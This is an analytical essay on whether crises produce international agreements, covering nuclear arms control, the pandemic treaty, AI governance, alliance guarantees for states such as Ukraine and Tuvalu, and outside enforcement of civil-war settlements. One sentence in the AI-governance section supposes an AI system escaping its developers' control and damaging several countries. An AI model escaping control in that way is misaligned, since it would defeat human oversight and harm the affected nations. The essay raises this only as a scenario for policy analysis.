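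The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still had strong opponents in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported it only with safeguards, including an active programme of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. With their support, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests make up about three-quarters of all nuclear tests, and most of them took place after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

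The leaders' letters suggest that the crisis affected them personally, but the treaty's content fits the public's fear of fallout better than the fear of stumbling into war. A separate agreement of June 1963 dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in October by setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which had struggled to exchange messages quickly during the crisis.

Both governments also had reasons for wanting a test ban that were largely unrelated to Cuba. They had recently completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping than France or China would have, since those countries were still developing their weapons. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China and had reason to make a Chinese bomb harder to build. The crisis probably hastened the treaty, but it is hard to show that there would have been no treaty without it.

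### The war scare of 1983 and the INF Treaty

In November 1983, NATO officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Some Soviet forces increased their readiness, and a British agent inside the KGB later reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for an attack. An American intelligence review in 1990 took this report seriously, but some historians who have studied Soviet-bloc records doubt that Soviet leaders came close to believing an attack was coming.

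The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, four years after the Able Archer scare. Very few people outside government knew about the scare, so it cannot have led to the treaty through public pressure. The public feared the new missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes two major waves of anti-nuclear protest, in the 1950s and the 1980s. Reagan and Gorbachev were receptive to the second, and both hoped to abolish nuclear weapons eventually. But the demonstrations of 1983 did not stop the deployments, and when the missiles arrived that November, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Because the treaty took four more years, a period of weak opposition to arms control after the crisis cannot explain it.

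There is better evidence that the scare affected Reagan. He wrote in his diary that month that the Soviet leaders seemed genuinely afraid of being attacked, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. But the scare did not give him the idea of abolishing land-based intermediate-range missiles, which he had proposed two years earlier, in November 1981.

The larger change came in Moscow, after new leaders took over. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during the scare, died in February 1984. Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and in February 1987 he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. The American deployments had also given Moscow a reason to bargain for the new missiles' removal, since some of them could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes.

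The treaty left a great deal out. It covered only two countries and only missiles launched from land. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the United States kept its missiles at sea and on aircraft. Neither side had to destroy the nuclear material in the warheads. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that governments often use arms control to gain an advantage, as well as to reduce the risk of war. Even leaders who want to avoid war may therefore prefer limits that cost their rival more. (The treaty itself lasted until 2019.)

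### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 did far more harm than the nuclear scares of 1962 and 1983, though it did not threaten the survival of states. The official death toll is more than 7 million. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a legally binding instrument on pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency.

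As of December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement still binds no state. States can sign it only after the World Health Assembly has adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). No state has therefore been able to ratify it. WHO says it will enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Because no state has signed, none has a signatory's duty under the law of treaties not to defeat the agreement's purpose. The Assembly's resolution only urges states to support that purpose in the meantime.

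Negotiators missed their first deadline for the pandemic treaty's annex on pathogen sharing, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that the delay cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect. A seventh round of talks ended in July without a breakthrough, according to AFP's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). After a ninth round in November, governments promised to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

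Governments disagree about what a country should receive in return for sharing samples and genetic data from a dangerous pathogen. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes a proposal from African countries to keep the samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer that wanted access would have to accept conditions on using the data and sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries, argued that governments will share quickly only if they can see what they will get in return.

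The pandemic made this dispute harder to settle. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes how national interests and "vaccine nationalism" dominated the response. A poor country that waited for vaccines in 2021 has good reason not to give away its samples in exchange for goodwill. Rich countries also learned that they could look after their own populations first. States now have a clearer idea of the danger, but also of how other states may treat them in the next pandemic.

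The agreement's main text avoids another dispute by giving the WHO no power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* explains. Wilkinson and colleagues add that important provisions on fair access to vaccines and on funding are missing or non-binding. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

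The sense of urgency has largely gone. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations at the September 2026 talks said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Taking more time may improve the annex, but agreement will become harder to reach as memories of the pandemic fade.

Governments changed an existing treaty much more quickly. In June 2024 they adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, which already bound nearly every country, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. Under the Regulations, amendments bind every party that does not object in time, so these did not need 60 ratifications.

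### The scares that led to nothing

Looking for the scare that preceded each famous treaty makes crises seem more likely to produce treaties than they are, because most of the many scares led to no treaty. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. The following month, NATO decided to deploy the missiles that the INF Treaty later abolished. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to set up a joint warning centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

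India and Pakistan mobilised nearly a million soldiers and came close to war in 2001–2002, but they did not agree to limit their nuclear weapons. In 2005 they agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests. Some scares can't produce public pressure at the time because they are secret. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported a launch of American missiles, and the public did not learn about it until the 1990s.

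Treaties also follow quiet periods. A fair test would need to compare how often they follow scares with how often they appear without them. In an invented example, historians divide the records of many countries into 100 five-year periods:

| Period | Treaty signed | No treaty | Share with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a scare | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| No recent scare | 8 | 32 | 20% |

Scares make no difference here, but 12 of the 20 treaties follow one. A researcher who studied only those 12 might conclude that crises produce treaties. The choice of starting date creates a similar problem. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis but nine years after the fallout scare of 1954. Allowing a longer gap makes it easier to find a scare before every treaty.

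Near-disasters are also an unusual sample because they include only crises in which someone avoided disaster. Kennedy and Khrushchev both chose to back away from war. Leaders that cautious may be more willing to sign treaties anyway, so their later cooperation is not necessarily an effect of the crisis. Leaders who would not have learned from the crisis might have gone to war instead, and historians would then not count the case as a near-disaster.

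Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that a large enough shock might have changed how it ended, so they examine the decisions along the way rather than relying mainly on the outcome. The same approach is useful for the successes too. The scares of 1962 and 1983 were each followed by a treaty whose main idea predated the scare, and both times Moscow changed its position after the scare. It is therefore more plausible that a crisis can help complete an agreement than that it can create one from nothing.

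### Whether AI rules need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues apply the argument to artificial intelligence. They think binding global rules are nearly impossible now because the United States and China put national advantage first. They also think China can't accept outside access to confidential models, and the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty. A serious AI accident or attack might briefly make inaction seem worse than cooperation. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks and giving technical institutes authority to respond.

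They expect a crisis to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers about equally, technical experts have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. Their main example of success is the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Their examples of failure include climate change and COVID-19, when governments argued about the origins of the disease and the WHO was too weak to coordinate them. They also cite WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but led to very little international governance, though Britain made reforms.

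The financial crisis shows that a crisis can produce effective coordination, but it leaves open whether one can produce a binding agreement between rivals. It led to the Basel III rules on bank capital, which countries put into their own law without being obliged to by a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which governments set up in 2009 to monitor financial risks, cannot issue legally binding rules either.

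The Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to two treaties within months. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had signed one convention on warning other countries about accidents and another on providing help. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published on both subjects. The convention on warnings took effect a month after it was signed because it needed the consent of only three states, compared with 60 for the Pandemic Agreement.

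Chernobyl also suggests that states can agree on a treaty without having suffered equally, if the treaty requires little of them. The accident hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, but all of them could benefit from being warned of future accidents. The convention on early notification let states decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither it nor the convention on assistance set safety standards for reactors. A treaty on reactor safety followed in 1994, and it relies on states reviewing each other's reports instead of on penalties.

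Rules made in a hurry can also be bad. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and take other measures against it. The resolution was legally binding but did not define terrorism, which left governments free to apply the word to their opponents. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules adopted after the 2008 crisis, and warn that unprepared governments could end up with badly designed AI rules. Preparing a draft in advance should reduce this problem, as long as the eventual crisis resembles the one the drafters had in mind.

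Preparation helps less if the crisis makes rivals more competitive. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union continued a huge missile build-up and roughly caught up with the United States by about 1970. Some of this was planned before the crisis, but the forced retreat gave Moscow another reason to want more missiles. An AI crisis could make rivals either more competitive or less. If a system escaped its developers' control and seriously damaged several countries, their governments would mostly learn how much they had to lose. If one state's AI gave it a decisive victory in a battle or a cyberattack, its rivals would also see how much they could gain, and might race to catch up, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

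## Binding guarantees sought by threatened states

A state that cannot match a dangerous rival's weapons can ask a stronger state to protect it. In 1953 South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, obtained a mutual defence treaty from the United States by threatening to wreck the armistice in the Korean War. The treaty gave South Korea some protection against the North. Rhee had wanted to fight on and unify the country by force. In a companion agreement of 1954, South Korea left its army under the operational control of the American-led UN Command, which gave Washington some protection against his trying to do so.

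In a 1991 article, the political scientist James Morrow analysed alliances between unequal states as an exchange. The weaker state gains security and gives up some autonomy over its policies. It may, for example, host foreign bases or consult its protector before making deals with other countries. The stronger state gains influence and accepts a greater risk of war.

The weaker state has good reasons to want its protector's promise in a treaty. It usually can't do much to retaliate if the protector breaks that promise, and it needs the promise to outlast the leader who made it.

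### Why guarantors resist

A treaty can lead a guarantor to fight for an ally when a pledge alone would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the guarantor would lose 50 by fighting for a small ally and 30 by letting it fall. Without a promise, it would stay out. Breaking a pledge would add 10 in lost reputation, but staying out would still be the smaller loss, at 40. Breaking a treaty would instead add 25, for a total of 55, so the guarantor would fight. An aggressor who understands this may decide not to attack.

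The guarantor still has to decide whether to sign. If the chance of an attack without any promise is 40 per cent, and the guarantor would lose 30 in an attack, its expected loss is 12 (0.40 × 30). Under the treaty it would lose 50 in an attack, so it gains from signing only if the chance of an attack falls below 24 per cent (12 ÷ 50). An ally that takes more risks because it feels protected could keep the chance above that level.

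The political scientist Glenn Snyder called the guarantor's fear of being dragged into a war "entrapment" and the weaker state's fear of being left without help "abandonment". Reducing one often increases the other. When the US Senate approved the mutual defence treaty with South Korea in 1954, it added an understanding that the United States had to help only against an outside attack on territory it recognised as lawfully under South Korean control. This meant that South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, could not invade the North and then claim American help under the treaty.

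Entrapment seems to be rare. Michael Beckley examined American military conflicts since 1945 and found only five episodes in which alliances arguably drew the United States in, including Vietnam and two crises over Taiwan. His 2015 article attributes this partly to loopholes that the United States wrote into its treaties. The finding suggests that guarantors exaggerate the danger, but also that their resistance to firm wording has helped keep it small.

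### The Budapest Memorandum and Article 5

Ukraine asked for a legal guarantee when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. In November 1994 its parliament approved joining the NPT on condition that the nuclear powers provide security guarantees in an international legal document. On 5 December, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, later explained that neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval. The Americans also insisted on "assurances" in English, because "guarantees" suggested a military commitment like the one to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both.

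| | Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memorandum that the United States calls non-binding | Ratified treaty |
| Main promise | To respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it | To treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all |
| Response to an attack | Consultations, and a request for UN Security Council action if the aggression involves nuclear weapons | Assistance to the member under attack |
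| Who chooses the response | The Security Council, where Russia has a veto | Each ally for itself |

The memorandum's legal status is disputed. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations as a treaty in 2014, but registration does not settle the question. The answer matters less than it might seem, because Russia seized Crimea that year despite already having a binding duty under the UN Charter not to use force against Ukraine. A friendship treaty Russia had signed in 1997, which recognised Ukraine's borders, was also in force. The United States and Britain kept their own promise to respect Ukraine's borders. A treaty with the same wording as the memorandum would not have obliged them to defend Ukraine.

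Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each ally to help, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally that sends ammunition and no soldiers could argue that it has complied. The drafters could have used firmer language like that of the Brussels Treaty of 1948, in which Britain, France and three smaller countries promised each other all the military and other help in their power. But American senators would not accept anything that seemed to commit the country to war automatically, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Article 11 adds that the parties will carry out the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

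NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies' collective response included sending radar aircraft to patrol American skies, while the United States began the war in Afghanistan largely outside NATO's command.

Article 5 of the NATO treaty lets each member decide how to respond to an attack on an ally. NATO's promise is more believable than this wording suggests because allies also plan together, share a command structure and station troops on each other's territory. An attack on Estonia would involve soldiers from several other countries within hours, and their governments would find it much harder to stay out.

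### Finland and Sweden

Before 2022, Finland and Sweden already had a binding promise of help. Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union obliges members to use all the means in their power to aid a member under attack, which is a firmer wording than NATO's. But the European Union had no military command comparable to NATO's, and the United States was not a member. Both countries also trained with NATO as partners, and neither had wanted to join.

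Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the debate in Finland and Sweden about joining NATO. It showed that Russia would start a large war against a neighbour, and that NATO countries would arm a partner but not fight for it. A Swedish security analysis that May concluded that Sweden's existing partnerships did not guarantee help if it were attacked. In Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, public support for membership rose from roughly a quarter before the invasion to about three-quarters by May, and parliament voted for it by 188 to 8. Russia had also demanded in December 2021 that NATO admit no new members, which threatened Finland's long-held option of joining later.

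Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022. Article 5 did not cover them until every ally had ratified their accession, so Britain signed political declarations promising to help if either was attacked. These pledges took days to arrange, but the treaty commitment took nearly 11 months for Finland and nearly 22 for Sweden, mainly because Turkey and Hungary delayed ratification. Turkey used its power to block accession to demand action against Kurdish militants and an end to restrictions on arms exports, so Sweden had to make concessions to a future ally before the treaty protected it.

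The two countries also gave up their freedom to stay out of other members' wars. They seem to have thought this a low price, and NATO apparently thought the risk of admitting them was low as well. The US Senate approved their membership by 95 votes to 1. Neither country was at war, and Finland could mobilise a large trained reserve, so an attack that would require the allies to keep their promise seemed unlikely. (Membership did not settle all of Finland's fears, as its withdrawal from the landmine ban shows.)

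### Ukraine's search for a guarantee

Ukraine is a much harder case for a guarantor because it is already at war with the country the guarantee would have to deter. At talks in Istanbul in March 2022, Ukraine offered to become permanently neutral in exchange for a promise firmer than NATO's Article 5. If Ukraine was attacked again, the guarantors would have had to consult briefly and then help by closing its airspace, supplying weapons or using force. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who reconstructed the talks from the drafts, found that Russia later wanted all the guarantors to agree before any of them acted. As a guarantor itself, Russia could then have blocked any response to its own attack. The Western governments that might have had to fight Russia had also not agreed to the guarantee.

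In 2024 Ukraine signed ten-year security agreements with the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others. These offered weapons, training and rapid consultations after a new attack, but no promise to fight. The Biden administration did not submit its agreement to the Senate.

By late 2026, the United States was discussing a guarantee for Ukraine modelled on NATO's Article 5. President Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff met Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin on 19 November. Kushner said Trump's answer to the idea was "absolutely", that he wanted the guarantees on paper, and that he would go through Congress (Kommersant, *Кушнер*, 2026). Kushner also said that any guarantee must be unlikely ever to be used (Zoria, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026). Trump would also have to be convinced that it clearly served American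 interests (Ukrinform, *Кушнер назвав умову, за якої Трамп може схвалити гарантії безпеки для України*).

These conditions make sense for a guarantor that wants to deter a war without fighting one. They are less reassuring to Ukraine, because whether anyone would use the guarantee depends mostly on Russia, and Russia's decision depends on whether it thinks the United States would fight.

Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, reported that American negotiators had privately excluded sending troops or setting up bases. President Zelensky told allies that he did not understand what the American commitments would then mean, and said he had seen nothing on paper. Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026) reported that he wanted both the United States and Europe to explain how they would respond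 to a new attack. Copying Article 5 word for word would not answer that question, because Article 5 lets each ally choose its response. Ukraine would also lack the troops and joint planning that make NATO's version believable.

The European position is more specific. After the Berlin meeting, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine said that "robust and legally binding" guarantees must be in place once a ceasefire takes effect. The text, which the German government published as Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026), lists what the guarantees "could include":

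- continued military, financial and technical support for Ukraine's armed forces
- participation in a ceasefire monitoring mechanism led by the United States
- a European-led multinational force, with American support, to operate in the air, at sea and on land
- a legally binding commitment to take measures to restore peace if Russia attacks again

The last item is "subject to national procedures" and leaves open whether those measures would include fighting. German law, for example, generally requires the Bundestag to approve military deployments abroad, so a binding German commitment might still depend on a vote after the attack. The United States took part in the meeting, but its leader was not among the four who issued the statement.

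Zelensky's preference for foreign troops, which Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026) also reported, follows an old argument. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that the small Allied garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for their governments to stay out of the war. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disputed this in 2021, arguing that small "tripwire" forces rarely deter, because an attacker may win before reinforcements arrive and casualties do not reliably push governments into war. If they are right, Ukraine needs a force large enough to slow an invasion, the kind Russia has most reason to oppose.

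Reports conflict over whether Russia would accept NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine. Kushner said Moscow appeared willing to, according to Daily Sabah's *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), but Zadorozhnyy and colleagues wrote that Russia still rejected them. Both accounts could be accurate if Russia would tolerate a vague promise but not foreign soldiers. If Moscow accepts a guarantee easily, it may be because it does not expect the guarantee to matter.

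As of late November 2026, no legislature could ratify an American guarantee because Kyiv had not yet seen a text. Washington wanted to settle the details as part of a final peace deal, while Zelensky wanted them in writing first. In his remarks, Kushner did not specify whether going "through Congress" meant a treaty or an ordinary law. When Zadorozhnyy asked about trusting the Trump administration, Zelensky said Ukraine needed guarantees lasting decades, not two years, so approval that binds only the current president would not be enough for him.

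15min's *„Politico“: JAV pateikė Ukrainai pasiūlymą, bet jis patiko ne visiems* reported that some European governments also feared vague American commitments to Ukraine could weaken confidence in NATO's Article 5. If the United States offered Ukraine an "Article 5-like" promise and then did little when Russia attacked, Estonia would reasonably wonder whether the United States would honour Article 5 itself. France, Italy and Britain favoured admitting Ukraine to NATO, according to a record of the Berlin meeting obtained by the *Kyiv Independent*, but admission requires every ally's consent.

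### Australia and Tuvalu

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, obtained a ratified treaty against a danger that no army can deter. Australia and Tuvalu signed the Falepili Union in November 2023, and it took effect in August 2024. (*Falepili* is a Tuvaluan word for the duties of good neighbours.)

| Subject | Australia's undertaking | Tuvalu's undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | To recognise that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite the rising sea, and to cooperate on adaptation | To work with Australia on adaptation |
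| Migration | To let Tuvaluans live, work and study in Australia, with access to public services, initially for up to 280 people a year | To keep its passport and immigration controls secure |
| Security | To help, on request, after a major natural disaster, a serious public health emergency or military aggression | To give Australian forces access when they are providing that help, and to agree any security arrangement with another country with Australia first |

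Australia's security promise to Tuvalu is binding, but it depends on Australian law and capacity. The treaty does not specify an amount of help or include a promise to cut emissions. When it was signed, Australia committed about A$17 million to reclaiming land in Tuvalu. By comparison, Criddle and Fox-Decent report that Kiribati's president wants wealthy countries to provide funding "in the billions" to raise part of Kiribati's land.

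The migration pathway to Australia is the most tangible benefit for Tuvalu. It allows 280 people to move each year, about 2.5 per cent of the population, so moving everyone would take roughly 40 years if the population stayed the same. Around 8,750 people, including family members, registered for the first ballot in 2025, though many of them may only want the option of leaving.

Critics object mainly to Australia's veto over Tuvalu's security arrangements. The treaty defines security broadly enough to include policing, border protection, cyber security, ports, telecommunications and energy, so Tuvalu might need Australia's agreement before letting a foreign company build a harbour. Australia had reason to want this power, since China had signed a security pact with Solomon Islands in 2022. Enele Sopoaga, a former prime minister of Tuvalu, promised to scrap the treaty. After an election in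 January 2024, the new government supported the treaty's broad aims but complained about the lack of consultation and wanted to protect Tuvalu's sovereignty. It went ahead with the treaty without changing the text.

The objection has some force because the two sides' duties are uneven. Australia has to provide security assistance only after a disaster or an attack, and only as far as it can, but its veto applies all the time. But Tuvalu can leave on twelve months' notice, and its choices were already limited. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau have given the United States broader authority over their defence in return for their citizens' right to live and work there without an annual cap.

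Tuvalu's right to leave the treaty will probably become less useful as more families depend on the migration pathway, because leaving would stop new migration as well as end Australia's veto. The value of Australia's recognition of Tuvalu's continued statehood is also harder to judge, because it does not bind other countries. That position gained some support in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice advised that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if it loses one of the elements of statehood.

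### How often allies keep their promises

Estimates of alliance reliability range from about a quarter to three-quarters, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | Period | Share of cases in which allies kept their commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Sabrosky, 1980 | 1816–1965 | 27%, counting only allies that fought alongside their partner |
| Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell, 2000 | 1816–1944 | About 75% |
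| Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2018 | 1816–2003 | About 50% overall, 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards |

Sabrosky asked whether allies joined a war, while Leeds, Long and Mitchell read the treaties and asked whether members had done what they promised. The second approach is a better measure of whether states honour commitments, because many alliances apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some require only neutrality. An ally that stays out of a war may therefore be keeping its promise. This also shows why a threatened state should read a treaty's conditions, since a reliable protector can still have no obligation to help it.

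Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures cover only alliances that were tested by war. In their data, states honoured 22 per cent of these alliance commitments after 1945. Defence pacts, the type Ukraine wants, were honoured about 41 per cent of the time over the whole period, which was below the average for all alliances. The post-1945 figure is weak evidence about NATO, because no outside state launched a full-scale war against a member's territory in Europe or North America during those years.

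Aggressors also choose whom to attack, so studies of how often allies keep their promises in war leave out the guarantees that deterred an attack. Suppose that 90 of 100 guarantors would fight and 10 would not, and that aggressors can usually tell which is which. If they attack one country with a reliable guarantor and five with unreliable ones, researchers will see allies keep their promises in only one war out of six, or 17 per cent, although 90 per cent of guarantors would have kept theirs.

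Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in 2011 that states with defence pacts suffer fewer attacks. Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged this in 2015 by comparing states before and after they formed alliances, and found no general deterrent effect. But states often look for allies when danger is already rising, which weakens this comparison. Finland would have faced a more hostile Russia after 2022 whether or not it joined NATO, so more Russian threats after accession would not show that membership had failed.

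Leeds also found, in a 2003 article, that states were more likely to break commitments if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed, or if they were major powers or non-democracies. The finding about major powers is a problem for threatened states, since few other countries are strong enough to protect them.

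## What enforcement mandates in armed conflicts show

A faction that makes peace in a civil war usually has to give up its army, because a country cannot reunite while it has two. Unlike a state whose ally deserts it, the faction would then have no army of its own if the other side broke the agreement. This makes the commitment problem especially severe, and the faction may refuse to sign even a peace it wants.

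Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rebel movement expects a payoff of 30 from fighting on, 60 from a settlement the government honours, and −100 if it disarms and the government then attacks. It should sign only if the chance of an attack is below about 19 per cent (30/160). If an attack would mean annihilation, which the rebels value at −1,000, they should sign only if the chance is below about 3 per cent (30/1,060).

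If crushing the rebels after they disarm would be worth 80 to the government, and honouring the settlement only 60, the rebels would be unwise to rely on its promise alone. An outsider can change the government's calculation by threatening a penalty of 50 for an attack. The government then does better to keep its word if it thinks the outsider is at least 40 per cent likely to act (20/50). A somewhat doubtful guarantee can therefore deter the government, but the rebels may still want a more certain one before they disarm.

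### Walter's case for outside guarantees

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter attributes the difference to disarmament. The two sides in a civil war often agree on land, elections or the shape of a new government, but they fail to make peace because neither can safely carry out the agreement.

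Disarming in stages only postpones the problem, because at some point one side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. A new police force or joint army does little to reassure the factions, since its members were recently fighting each other. According to Walter, an outsider can provide the missing security if it has its own reasons to care about the outcome, has enough force to punish either side, and shows its resolve, for example by stationing troops where the factions gather to disarm.

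Walter tested this on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. A settlement counted as successful only if both sides had negotiated it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the war stopped for at least five years. A public promise to intervene counted as a weak guarantee, 500 or more soldiers as a moderate one, and 10,000 or more as a strong one. In 24 of the wars the two sides never held serious talks, and one side won each of those wars. The other 17 divide as follows.

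| Wars with serious talks | Successful settlement | One side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Without one | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory quite well. The factions had no organised armies of their own to disband, so making peace did not expose them to a surprise attack.

Rival explanations fit the evidence much less well. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, and a mediator made no measurable difference once talks had begun. Long and bloody wars were more likely to produce talks, but those talks were no more likely to succeed. A military stalemate helped, though less than a guarantee.

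Walter noticed that the factions accepted weaker guarantees when the settlement itself gave them more protection, so the fact that all six guarantees worked does not necessarily mean that their strength was unimportant.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Protection within the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | A promise from the emperor of Ethiopia | A southern regional government with its own revenue, and an army command in the south drawn equally from both sides |
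| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | Self-governing zones for the Contra rebels, while the Sandinistas kept command of the army |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Reserved seats in parliament for whites, and assembly points for the rebels near friendly borders |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A cabinet divided equally between the two sides |
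| Lebanon, 1976 | A Syrian-led force of about 30,000 | Almost none |

Robert Mugabe, who led one of the Zimbabwean rebel movements, said that foreign troops at the assembly points were "really vital" because they kept the Rhodesian army from attacking. He had earlier said he would rather let the whites have every seat in parliament than let them keep the army.

### How well the finding has held up

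The perfect record rests on only six guarantees and depends on how Walter classified some awkward cases. In Chad in 1979, three African countries promised a peacekeeping force that did not arrive on time, and the war resumed. Fighting also resumed in Laos and Vietnam after foreign forces left following the ceasefires of 1973. Walter counts all three as wars without a guarantee. That is reasonable if a guarantee means an outsider who stays, but a faction deciding whether to disarm cannot know in advance whether the outsider will stay. Lebanon in 1976 counts as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

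If Chad, Laos and Vietnam count as guarantees and Lebanon in 1976 as a failure, five of the nine cases with a guarantee succeeded (56 per cent), compared with two of the eight without one (25 per cent). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. This reclassification is harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on leaving out promises that outsiders broke.

Outsiders might also offer guarantees only where peace was likely anyway. To check this, Walter compared only the wars with serious talks, which helps a little, and read the history of the negotiations, which is stronger evidence. If guarantees were a formality, the parties should have signed and carried out their agreements as soon as they had settled their political differences, but they often went on to argue about security. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed on a joint army and on sharing power,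 but Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement.

Walter's 2002 book *Committing to Peace* extended the data to 1992 and softened the claim to say that talks with outside help "almost always" succeeded. It also added a second requirement, that the settlement guarantee each side a share of power. In its data, 62 per cent of negotiations led to a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of them.

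Other researchers have since supported a weaker version of the argument. Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild examined 38 settlements reached between 1945 and 1998 and found in 2001 that peace lasted longer if a third party agreed to enforce the settlement. The evidence does not support Walter's stronger claim that peacekeepers help only when backed by a promise of force. In El Salvador, for example, the rebels disarmed in 1992, monitored by UN observers and police who could not have fought either army, and the war did not restart.

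### How a UN enforcement mandate comes about

Most of Walter's guarantors were single states acting for their own reasons. The UN Security Council can also authorise outsiders to use force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then impose sanctions (Article 41) or authorise military action (Article 42). A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

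The Charter's drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council through standing agreements under Article 43. Johnstone's *Revitalising UN Collective Security* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate such agreements but gave up by 1947, and no state has ever concluded one. The University at Buffalo's *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions* (2019) notes that the UN still has no standing army. Every operation therefore depends on states volunteering troops.

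Full-scale enforcement has been very rare. Johnstone lists the operations to defend South Korea in 1950, expel Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, and protect civilians in Libya in 2011. The Security Council could act on Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Between 1991 and 2023, Russia cast 35 vetoes, the United States 19 and China 15.

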